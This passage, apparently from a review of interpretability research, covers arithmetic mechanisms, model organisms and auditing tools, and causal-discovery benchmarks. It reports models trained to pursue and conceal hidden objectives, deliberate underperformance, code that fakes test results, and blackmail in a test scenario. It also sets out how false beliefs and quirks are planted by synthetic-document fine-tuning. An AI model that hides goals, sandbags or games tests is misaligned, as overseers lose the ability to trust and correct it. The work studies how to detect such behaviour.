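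This resembles the schoolbook method, except that the model writes the leftmost digit first and has to anticipate the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column adds up to 5, and the columns to its right add up to 14 and 11. Those two columns contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds, so the carry is 1 and the first digit is 6. The model appears to represent the 1.51 as a continuous quantity and round it down. A small error wouldn't change the carry here, but if the true value were 0.99, overestimating it by 0.02 would change the carry from 0 to 1. Wen and colleagues found that the model's mistakes are typically off by one and cluster near such thresholds. An approximate carry of this kind might also help explain why researchers had so little success in locating an exact carried digit in Gemma for the MIB benchmark.

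Qwen3-4B therefore uses a more orderly procedure than a bag of heuristics, but one step is a noisy estimate. Mixtures of heuristics and exact computation may be common. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which studies comparisons rather than sums, notes that the two can coexist in the same model.

Outside researchers can study stronger commercial models only through their answers. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) predicts how accuracy falls as the numbers get longer, using a formula that assumes a model handles all lengths the same way. The formula fitted the addition accuracy of Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for the more capable Gemini Pro. When the prompt prescribed a specific digit-by-digit procedure, the formula fitted all three. The paper suggests that without such a prompt, Gemini Pro may use different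 algorithms for different lengths.

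## Facts and behaviours fine-tuned into large models, and the traces they leave

Researchers make a model organism by training one more fact or behaviour into a finished language model, a step called fine-tuning. The model organism has the size and general abilities of a real model, but the added fact or behaviour may be so easy to detect that finding it is weak evidence that a method would find anything else.

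### Planting a false rule about cakes

Several studies plant the claim that the standard temperature for baking a cake is 450°F, when it is actually 350°F. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted this and other false claims in Llama 3.3 70B by synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which works as follows:

1. The researchers write several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences.
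2. A language model lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles. It then proposes specific documents, writes them and revises them, until there are 40,000.
3. The researchers put a fixed tag in front of each document and add 40,000 ordinary web texts.
4. They fine-tune the model to predict the next token throughout this mixture, as in its original training.

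Without the tag and the web texts, the model brings up the planted claim too often in answers to unrelated questions.

Transcript distillation (TD) fine-tunes a model on conversations that demonstrate a behaviour, rather than on documents that describe it, as SDF does. To plant the cake rule this way, a researcher would tell one model to give baking advice based on 450°F, then fine-tune a second model to reproduce its replies. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used 3,000 demonstrations and 3,000 ordinary conversations for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user. For the SDF versions, they generated 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which an invented assistant, PRISM-4, showed the behaviour, then told the fine-tuned model that it was PRISM-4.

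### How deeply a model holds a planted fact

A model that only repeats "450°F" when asked about cakes would be a poor substitute for one that learned the temperature in ordinary training. Slocum and colleagues therefore tested whether models use a planted claim in other tasks, maintain it when challenged, and represent it internally as true. They compared SDF with instructions in the prompt and with direct edits to selected weights.

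For the cake rule, the indirect tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models applied most claims in such tasks with SDF or prompting, but not with direct editing. Only the SDF models usually kept to the claim both when the researchers told them that their training had included something false and when another model argued against the claim over four turns. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made no consistent difference in Qwen3-32B.

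SDF worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The internal evidence is also mixed. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones, and it classified most SDF claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it did the same for claims that appeared only in the prompt, which models often gave up under pressure, so this test is easy to pass.

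For a stricter test, the team planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes to separate false claims from true ones and tested them on subjects that included some left out of the probes' training. The probes caught most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented news from after the model's training data ended. One probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. A method could therefore find a planted fact by detecting the style of the documents used to plant it, which would not help with facts learned in ordinary training.

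*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that the main problem is measurement, because language models have belief-like tendencies rather than well-defined beliefs that can be checked.

### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a more ambitious test. They trained a hidden objective into a model, and four teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. It concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and so shape what it learns. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers, a language model can score well by padding its answers.

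The training included synthetic documents describing 52 such biases. Marks and colleagues also trained the model to exploit such biases and to conceal this. Anthropic later repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B, first training it on the documents in a format that imitates additional pretraining. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, the new model pursued the objective in situations unlike its training and hid it from automated questioning.

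Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the original objective. Auditors can therefore uncover a concealed objective, but the game tested only one model with one objective, and it can't be repeated with people who already know the answer. Auditors did worse in another 2025 game, where they had to identify models that deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. They classified only one of five models correctly.

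AI agents can repeat such an investigation as often as needed. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes agents that uncovered hidden goals in tests. The company also uses them in its audits of frontier models. In AuditBench, one target model was sceptical of AI regulation but hid this. An agent that could only chat with the model identified the behaviour in one of 16 attempts. When the agent could also see the most active SAE latents, some of which concerned AI governance, it succeeded in eight. Across all the target models, however, SAEs helped little.

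### Reading the planted subject from unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that many planted facts and behaviours are visible even when the model processes text that has nothing to do with them. Their method is a form of model diffing, which compares a fine-tuned model with the model it came from. They ran both models on 10,000 web texts and, at the middle layer, computed

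$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{n=1}^{10{,}000}\Big(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\Big)$$

for each of the first five token positions $j$. Here $h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_n)$ and $h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)$ are the activations of the fine-tuned and original models on text $x_n$. Averaging removes whatever varies between texts. If the differences on three texts are (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), for example, the average is (2, 0), which is the part they share.

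The team read this vector in two ways, first by translating it into tokens with the logit lens and Patchscope. The logit lens treats the vector as if it were the model's final activation and converts it into a score for each token. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that repeats a few words in a fixed pattern, and the model's next prediction shows which word the vector resembles. For Gemma 3 1B with the cake facts, the top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful".

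The other way was steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes. When the researchers asked the steered cake model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a cake-baking method.

The study covered 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been given false facts through synthetic document finetuning (SDF). Six had been trained on bad advice in one area, such as finance, and had become more broadly misaligned. Six had been trained to play a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. Depending on the type of organism and the model, 20% to 80% of the top Patchscope tokens were relevant to the subject of the finetuning.

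To test whether the traces were useful, the team gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send a few prompts to both models. Another language model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5. For a false fact, a grade of 2 required identifying the general topic, and higher grades required details such as the 450°F figure.

| Information available to the agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
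|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Traces | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With the traces, the agent did more than twice as well as the comparison agent on the broad objective and, according to the paper, over 30 times better on specific details. The second ratio is large mainly because the comparison agent almost never found the details. Even with the traces, the agent scored below 4 for 70% of the organisms.

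Ordinary chat training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, left little or no readable trace, and models adapted to a somewhat broader domain fell in between. This result is more important for transfer, because it suggests that a method that succeeds on these organisms may fail on changes that come from broader training. Minder and colleagues also compared fine-tuned chat models with their versions from before chat training, so the difference included both the chat training and the fine-tuning. The agent still identified the planted facts about as well as when the difference included only the fine-tuning.

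### Overfitting, and what mixing removes

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by making cakes more likely everywhere, without checking the context. They tested this by taking the fine-tuned model's activation and replacing only the part that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the original model:

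$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}.$$

If $\bar\delta$ points along the first axis, the fine-tuned activation is (5, 2) and the original is (1, 3), the result is (1, 2).

If the model has overfitted, replacing the activation along the tested direction should make it worse at predicting the synthetic documents and better at predicting ordinary web text. Both happened in Qwen3 1.7B and in a small Llama 3.2 model. Gemma 3 1B became worse at predicting the synthetic documents, as expected, but also slightly worse at predicting web text. Replacing the activation along control directions did similar damage in that model, so the web-text half of the test was inconclusive.

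If overfitting causes the traces, making the training data less uniform should weaken them. Minder and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of web text into a fixed set of 40,000 synthetic documents. Even 4,000 web texts weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 no agent averaged a grade above 2. But Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well, and some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B even with 80,000 web texts. Slocum and colleagues' standard recipe already uses equal amounts of synthetic documents and web text, so two models with the same planted fact can differ greatly in how visible it is, depending on the training mix.

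Later work suggests that mixing hides part of the trace without removing it. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' logits instead of their activations. At each position in a collection of web texts, it lists the tokens whose logits rose most during fine-tuning, then counts which tokens appear on these lists most often. This can reveal changes too small to affect what the model writes. For example, if the logit of "cake" rises by 3 while the others stay the same, a probability of one in a million becomes about 20 in a million, and the model will still almost never write the word.

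Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixing ratio, up to two web texts per synthetic document, and led to better grades for the agent. Some of the tokens it finds reflect only the style of the training data. In a model with planted facts about cakes and code comments, one group of tokens was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents.

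Not every narrow fine-tune leaves a trace that the activation method can read. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to make biased medical decisions, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. Without any data mixing, all their training recipes scored at least 0.989 on a scale where 1 means no readable trace. Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to. Their models learned only which answer to choose, from about 2,000 examples per bias, including some that showed when not to apply it. Such training is less likely to make a model favour the same words in every context than training on 40,000 documents about cakes.

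### Do simpler comparisons work as well?

The crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, is a more elaborate tool for comparing models. It learns features from two models together and can identify features specific to one of them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts it to narrow fine-tuning. The adapted method found latents that influence the planted behaviour in all ten organisms tested, whereas two versions of an existing design did so in only four. It found no such latents when comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, so it does not seem to report differences that don't exist. But neither test measures how much it would miss after broad training.

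Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, asked whether such comparisons need interpretability. They collected two models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts and compared them in two ways. In the simple method, a language model noted how each pair of replies differed, and the researchers grouped and summarised these notes. In the other, they passed both sets of replies through a separate model with an SAE and looked for latents that were active more often on one set. The two methods described the differences about equally accurately. The SAE descriptions tended to concern particular words or symbols, while the simple method described broader behaviour.

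Both methods detected harmful advice from a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. But both missed the planted behaviour in a Gemma model trained to assume its user is female. Instead, they found side effects of the training, including shorter, less detailed replies that were sometimes repetitive or incomplete. The simple method also found invented facts, and the SAE method found low-level oddities, such as patterns in where the text ended. The assumption never appeared in the replies, so no comparison of outputs could have revealed it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have helped.

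They also applied both methods to two versions of a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods detected that the newer version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of replies containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. This shows that the methods can find real, undocumented changes in a commercial model, but nobody can calculate how many they missed without a list of all the changes.

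### When narrow fine-tuning is still worth studying

Companies train frontier models on much of the internet and then on a varied mixture of tasks. Narrow fine-tuning differs from this in several ways besides making one subject unusually prominent. The training data cover only a small part of what the model does, so its other behaviour can drift. The broad misalignment that follows training on bad financial advice is one example, and the Gemma model's short, repetitive replies may be another. What the model learns may also be more fragile when the context changes, though the evidence from SDF is mixed, since most of the plausible claims survived a debate. The order of the data could also matter, as could the fact that many of these studies train small add-on weights instead of the whole model.

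Some results from narrow fine-tunes may still be relevant despite these differences. If researchers understand why something happens, they may be able to predict whether it will happen elsewhere. For example, a theory of subliminal learning, the process by which number sequences produced a preference for cats, suggests that it should occur in other kinds of training under certain conditions. Some future misaligned models might also resemble today's model organisms if a hidden goal affected their activations even during unrelated tasks.

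Narrow fine-tuning also happens in practice. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune its models on their own data, and companies' own later training stages are narrower than pretraining. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic now uses SDF to align its Claude models, with documents based on the principles it wants them to follow. In one experiment, training on such documents and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced a model's rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%.

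This makes SDF organisms more relevant to frontier models than they were when SDF was only a research tool. But in its experiments, Anthropic trained models on the documents first and on conversations afterwards, while in most of the organisms Minder and colleagues studied, the narrow training came last. Only researchers with access to the internals of a finished Claude model could test whether the early documents leave an equally readable trace in it.

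## The same behaviour planted in different ways

If training leaves traces of its own, a tool's score on a model organism may depend as much on the training as on the tool. Two studies from 2026 test this by planting the same behaviours in several ways and applying the same tools to every version. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski et al.) used small models and harmless quirks, while AuditBench (Sheshadri et al.) used a 70-billion-parameter model and more worrying behaviours. In both studies, the tools' success depended heavily on the training method.

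### Three quirks and seven training methods

Szablewski and colleagues chose three quirks. One group of models gives false baking advice, such as baking a cake at 450°F or cooling it in the freezer. A second favours Italian dishes when a user asks an open question about food, and a third brings up submarines in military discussions.

They trained each quirk into a model in seven ways. Six of these came after the model's normal training: SDF, TD and direct preference optimisation (DPO), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Here, only the preferred answer in each pair showed the quirk.

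The seventh method added the quirk during normal training. OLMo 2 1B is an open model whose published training data includes 378,301 preference pairs. Szablewski and colleagues altered or added less than 2.5% of the pairs and repeated the stage of training that uses them. For the Italian-food quirk, they rewrote the preferred answer in about 4,500 pairs. A company could accidentally introduce a quirk in much the same way, through a slight bias in its own data.

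They also used a second base model, Gemma 3 1B. Three quirks, seven methods and two base models gave 42 models. Retraining the OLMo cake models twice with the data in a different order added 14, and regenerating the training data for the submarine quirk added five, for a total of 61.

A quirk that a model shows more often might be easier to detect for that reason alone, so the team adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until all models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Among the OLMo models, the quirk appeared in 23% to 31% of answers about cakes, 9% to 15% of answers about food, and 75% to 81% of answers about the military. On unrelated prompts, it appeared in 0.14% of answers on average. The team left the SDF submarine models out of the main comparisons because their ordinary replies made the quirk too easy to guess.

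They also trained 96 students by distillation, in which a fresh model learns from an existing model's answers. They paired OLMo teachers with Gemma students and vice versa, because a student built on the same base model as its teacher might pick up the quirk through subliminal learning. Most teachers were the models described above, and the rest were ordinary models prompted to show the quirk.

### Four ways to read an activation difference

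In the main comparisons, all four tools work on activation differences between the planted model and a reference model, as in the study by Minder and colleagues. The researchers interpret these differences in one of four ways:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The researchers insert the difference into the oracle and ask what it contains. Another language model reads 250 of the oracle's descriptions and guesses the quirk.
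- Difference steering adds the difference to the activations while the planted model writes. A language model compares the steered and unsteered texts and guesses the quirk.
- The logit lens converts the difference directly into a score for each token.
- The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, first corrects for what later layers would do to the difference.

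Leaving out normalisation, the two lenses compute

$$\text{logit lens: } W_U\,\delta_\ell, \qquad \text{Jacobian lens: } W_U\,J_\ell\,\delta_\ell, \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

Here $\delta_\ell$ is the difference at layer $\ell$, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a final activation into token scores, and $J_\ell$ is the average effect on the last layer, $L$, of a small change at layer $\ell$. Suppose the difference at a middle layer is (1, 0), the later layers turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), and the token "submarine" corresponds to the direction (0, 1) at the last layer. The logit lens then gives "submarine" a score of 0 at the middle layer, while the Jacobian lens gives it 1. The two lenses agree at the last layer because no later layers remain to change the difference.

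In the oracle and steering tests, a language model guesses the quirk without having been told it. In the tests of the two lenses, a judge who has been told the quirk counts the relevant tokens, so a high lens score doesn't mean that an auditor would have recognised the quirk.

### How much the training method matters

The OLMo submarine models show how much scores can vary between models that behave the same way. The logit-lens score below is the total probability of submarine-related tokens among the 100 most likely tokens, averaged over positions in the text.

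| Training method | Answers with the quirk | Score, second-to-last layer | Score, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO within normal training | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| DPO afterwards, mixed data | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| DPO afterwards, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| TD, mixed data | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| TD, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

At the last layer, the unmixed TD model has the highest score of the five models, 20 times the lowest, but one layer earlier it has the lowest score. Two researchers who looked at neighbouring layers could therefore draw opposite conclusions about which training method makes a quirk easiest to read.

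The ranking of training methods also seldom stayed the same from one quirk to another. At OLMo's last layer, the logit lens gave cake-related tokens a probability of 2.4% in the unmixed SDF model and less than 0.01% in the mixed DPO model. For Italian food, the order reversed, with 0.02% for SDF and 1.0% for DPO. The smallest of these scores may be noise, but the reversal doesn't depend on their exact values.

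With oracles and steering, the base models OLMo and Gemma gave similar rankings for Italian food but substantially different ones for cakes. When the team regenerated the submarine training data with a language model, the quirk generally became harder to find, although the training methods and the quirk rate stayed about the same. The order of the training data mattered little, but the team checked this only on the cake models, where the tools did so poorly that the scores had little room to vary.

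Models with quirks mixed into normal training had the lowest or second-lowest scores with oracles and steering for almost every quirk and base model. Activation oracles identified the quirks in these models 10.8% of the time, compared with 41.1% for trained models overall. The logit lens results for the Italian food quirk were an exception to this pattern of low scores.

Distillation had a similar effect and took far fewer resources. Oracles identified the quirk in students of trained teachers only 16.3% of the time. The rate was 28.9% for students of TD models, 21.7% for students of SDF models and 5.6% for students of DPO models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data have an unnatural style that reveals the quirk, whereas a student learns from answers in its teacher's ordinary style. However, distillation doesn't always hide a quirk, since oracles did well on students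 of teachers that had only followed an instruction. Some of those students also showed the quirk more often on unrelated prompts, which complicates the comparison.

Damage from training might explain some of the variation. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 of the OLMo models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their original abilities. Its score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge and 0.61 with the quality of ordinary chat. But in their own clinical models, the relationship depended on the planted bias. The Jacobian lens found more relevant tokens in race-bias models with higher medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49) and fewer in gender-bias models with better chat quality (−0.40). Researchers therefore can't correct a tool's score just by measuring how much ability a model has lost.

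### The dispute over mixing in other data

Minder and colleagues found that adding web text to the training documents made planted facts much harder to read from activations. Szablewski and colleagues expected unrelated data to have the same effect, but their results were inconsistent. In eight comparisons of mixed and unmixed OLMo models, the oracles' accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four. Among students, mixing lowered accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the teacher was a TD model and raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher was an SDF model.

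Minder and colleagues fixed the number of synthetic documents, so part of the drop in readability may have come from a weaker planted fact, at least in Llama 3.2 1B. Szablewski and colleagues instead held the rate of the behaviour constant, which sometimes required more quirk data for a mixed model. The mixed DPO version of the OLMo cake model saw about 6,750 cake examples, compared with 2,688 for the unmixed version. The extra examples could have cancelled the effect of dilution.

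The amount of training also differed greatly. The SDF cake models in the *Lottery* study were trained on at most 1,440 documents, including the unrelated ones. Minder and colleagues found that training on fewer documents weakens the trace, so these models may have had a weaker trace for mixing to remove.

Minder and colleagues tested mixing only on SDF, and they measured its effect with token readouts and steering. Only two of the eight oracle comparisons involved SDF. The most comparable test in the *Lottery* study is the logit lens, and its usable results lean towards lower scores for mixed models. About 36% of the chat dataset that Szablewski and colleagues used for mixing was duplicates, so the added data were less varied than they had intended.

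The two findings are therefore compatible. Adding web text to a large, fixed set of synthetic documents weakens the trace, but a mixed model that shows its quirk as often as an unmixed one is not reliably a harder test. Researchers could settle the question by applying one tool to SDF models with matched quirk rates, some trained on 1,000 documents and others on 40,000.

Mixing can also introduce new traces. When Wang, Bau and Wallace added chat data to their clinical models, 11.1% of the models' written reasoning came out as bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. This is one reason they advise against mixing in chat data by default.

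### Fifty-six models that hide a behaviour

AuditBench extends the comparison to Llama 3.3 70B. Its 14 behaviours include inventing citations, flattering the user and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour once with SDF and once with TD. They then trained each of these 28 versions further in two separate ways, producing 56 models. Both kinds of training discouraged the model from admitting the behaviour when asked, but one was more effective.

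The investigator is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. By default, it can only chat with the target model and set the target model's instructions. In other runs, it has one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent lists ten guesses, and the run counts as a success if any of them is right. The agent investigates each model 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. In that tool, a separate language model writes up to 100 varied openings, the target model continues them as plain text outside the chat format, and the tool returns all the continuations. When the agent had to write the openings itself, success stayed at about 35%. The tool worked best on SDF models, with success rates above 80%. This makes sense because these models learned their behaviour from documents, and continuing a document resembles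 that training. On the TD models with the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Five of the tools were white-box: activation oracles, SAEs, the logit lens and two forms of steering. The figures in the last row follow from the overall averages.

| How the model was trained | Chat alone | Average with a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| SDF, weaker training against confession | 40.2% | 46.9% |
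| TD, weaker training against confession | 33.5% | 34.4% |
| Either method, stronger training against confession | 34% | 31% |

Testing only the first type of model would have suggested that looking inside the target helps, but the same tools made the agent perform slightly worse on models with the stronger training.

Scores also depend on how well a tool is built. Steering towards honesty was the worst option in AuditBench, with 22.3% across all models. But *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an improved version that reached 83–91% on the SDF models, compared with 35–39% for the original. That is about as good as the best black-box tool on these models. The reported test did not include the TD models, so it doesn't show whether the improvement carries over to them. Still, AuditBench's first results are only weak evidence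 that white-box tools are inherently worse.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also evaluated the tools without the agent. They asked a language model that knew the hidden behaviour whether each output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on this test but did not help the agent find the behaviour. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

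Agents may underuse a good tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could choose how to begin the target model's answers, they often picked words the model would probably have written anyway.

A tool can also distract the agent. In one set-up, the agent could read summaries from Petri, an automated system that tests a model in prepared scenarios. Agents that read them questioned the target model only about a third as often as agents without them. They found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents that could only chat. The summaries did help agents find another behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, in 41 runs instead of 17. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

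The third reason is that recognising evidence is easier than working out what it means. With the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the SAE latents helped because they led the agent to ask about AI policy. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results and presenting it as a real solution. The SAE again produced relevant latents, including one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who already knew about the cheating would have counted that latent as a success, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't check for this kind of cheating.

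This matters for the *Lottery* results too, because its logit-lens and Jacobian-lens scores come from a judge told what the quirk is. A better agent might narrow the gap, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model, far weaker than the strongest ones available in December 2026.

### Auditing without a reference model

The two studies have nearly opposite weaknesses. The *Lottery* study matches how often each version shows its quirk, but its models are tiny, its quirks are harmless, and it alters only one stage of normal training. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks from earlier stages to be even harder to detect, but they have not tested this. AuditBench uses a much larger model and more realistic behaviours, but it doesn't match the strength of those behaviours across training methods, so some of the difference between SDF and TD models may come from how strongly they show the behaviour. AuditBench's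 main results also all use one base model. The agent may find real faults in Llama that nobody planted, and reporting these counts as a wrong answer.

Both teams recommend testing tools on models trained in several different ways. Szablewski and colleagues also recommend matching and reporting quirk rates, and including students of DPO-trained teachers as difficult cases that take few resources to produce. Sheshadri and colleagues add that nobody knows which training method best approximates a future frontier model, so a tool's average success across the available methods doesn't estimate its success on such a model.

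The lack of a reference model is a more basic obstacle. In the OLMo submarine model with the highest logit-lens score, the tokens related to the quirk had a total probability of 0.687 when the lens was applied to the activation difference, but 0.000012 when it was applied to the planted model alone. The comparison between training methods also depended on the reference model. For Italian food, oracles gave the different versions very different scores with a reference model and roughly equal scores without one. AuditBench's white-box tools had no reference model, which may be one reason they helped so little.

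A company can compare a finished frontier model with an earlier version, but the difference between them includes everything the model has learned since. For a planted quirk, researchers can build a closer match by repeating the training without the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues tried this and found that oracles and steering often gave similar results with either comparison model, while the logit-lens results changed considerably. Researchers couldn't build this closer match for a quirk that arose by accident, because they wouldn't know which data to leave out.

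These differences affect how much an auditor can learn from an unsuccessful search. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden quirk and uses a tool that never gives false alarms. An unsuccessful search lowers that estimate to about 13% if the tool finds 41.1% of quirks, as the oracles did in the trained models, but only to about 17% if it finds 16.3%, as they did in the students. The auditor cannot tell which rate applies to a frontier model.

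A newer method can work without examining activations, but it doesn't fully avoid the problem. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of add-on weights on hundreds of fine-tuned models with known behaviours, so that a model with these weights describes its own behaviour when asked. On AuditBench, this raised the agent's success rate to 59%, slightly above the best black-box tool. The method relies on many models fine-tuned from the same starting model, and it works less well on behaviours the starting model already had. In a test with two AuditBench behaviours, the models described them in 22% and 26% of answers when the behaviour came from later fine-tuning, but in 8% and 10% when the starting model already had it.

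## How simulated benchmarks misled causal discovery

A tool that finds a planted behaviour may only be detecting a side effect of how researchers built the testbed. Causal discovery, a field that tries to work out from data which variables cause which, had this problem with its own benchmarks, and researchers identified the side effect in 2021. From measurements of exercise, weight and blood pressure in many people, for example, a causal discovery method might infer that exercise affects weight and weight affects blood pressure. The method outputs a graph with arrows from causes to effects. Most methods assume the graph has no loops, so no variable can indirectly cause itself.

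### Simulated graphs and NOTEARS

Without experiments, the direction of the arrows can be impossible to determine. If A affects B, B affects C, and the noise in all three is normally distributed but of unknown size, a chain running from C to A can fit the data just as well. To find out whether a method gets the arrows right, researchers need data whose true graph they know. Few real datasets come with one, so they usually simulate. They draw a random graph, give each arrow a random weight, and calculate each variable from its causes plus some noise:

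$$X_j = \sum_i w_{ij} X_i + N_j.$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the arrow from variable $i$ to variable $j$, or zero if there is no arrow, and $N_j$ is the noise. *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (Gentzel, Garant and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 91 papers from 2014 to 2018 that evaluated a causal method. Of these, 74 used synthetic data, and 30 of those used nothing else. Only six papers checked predictions about interventions against data from a real system.

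The number of possible graphs grows extremely fast with the number of variables, so many older methods add or remove one arrow at a time. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, found a way to adjust all the weights together. Their method, NOTEARS, looks for the weights that predict each variable from the others with the smallest squared error, subject to the condition

$$h(W) = \mathrm{tr}\big(e^{W \circ W}\big) - d = 0,$$

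where $d$ is the number of variables and $W \circ W$ is the matrix of squared weights. The condition holds exactly when the graph has no loops. For two variables with an arrow of weight $a$ in one direction and $b$ in the other, $h$ works out as $2\cosh(ab) - 2$. That is about 1.09 if both weights are 1, and it reaches zero only when one of the arrows disappears. Because $h$ changes smoothly with the weights, standard optimisation software can do the search.

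Zheng and colleagues tested NOTEARS on simulated graphs with up to 100 variables and positive or negative weights of magnitude 0.5 to 2. On graphs with many arrows, it clearly beat fast greedy search, an established method, and its lead grew with the number of variables. Successors such as GOLEM (2020) also came very close to the true graphs in simulations.

NOTEARS had no such lead on real data. Zheng and colleagues used measurements of 11 proteins and other molecules in human immune cells, whose relationships biologists have agreed to represent with a graph of 20 arrows. NOTEARS and fast greedy search each proposed a graph that needed 22 corrections (arrows to add, delete or reverse), while a graph with no arrows would have needed 20.

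### Sorting variables by variance

*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) explained the gap between NOTEARS's results on simulated and real data. In the usual simulations, each variable inherits variation from its causes and adds its own noise, so variance tends to grow along the causal order.

Take a chain in which A affects B and B affects C, both with weight 1.5, and every variable has noise with variance 1. The variances are

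$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = 1, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(B) = 1.5^2 \times 1 + 1 = 3.25, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(C) = 1.5^2 \times 3.25 + 1 \approx 8.31.$$

Sorting the variables by variance gives A, B, C, which is the causal order. If a researcher standardises the data by dividing each variable by its standard deviation, all three variances become 1 and no longer reveal the order.

Varsortability measures how much of the causal order the variances reveal:

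$$v = \frac{\sum_{k}\sum_{(i \to j) \in E^k} \mathrm{inc}\big(\mathrm{Var}(X_i), \mathrm{Var}(X_j)\big)}{\sum_{k}\sum_{(i \to j) \in E^k} 1}.$$

$E^k$ contains every pair of variables with a path of $k$ arrows from the first to the second, and $\mathrm{inc}$ is 1 if the variance rises along the path, ½ if it stays the same and 0 if it falls. The variance rises for all three such pairs in the chain (A and B, B and C, A and C), so $v = 1$. After standardisation, $v = ½$, which is no better than guessing. In Reisach and colleagues' simulations, which closely followed earlier benchmarks, $v$ averaged above 0.94.

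A method that minimises squared error uses this clue even if it wasn't designed to. For A and B alone, nothing predicts A under the correct arrow, so the error is the variance of A plus the noise in B, a total of 2. The reversed arrow leaves 3.25 for B and 0.31 for A, a total of 3.56, so the method selects the correct direction. With standardised data, both directions leave a total of 1.31.

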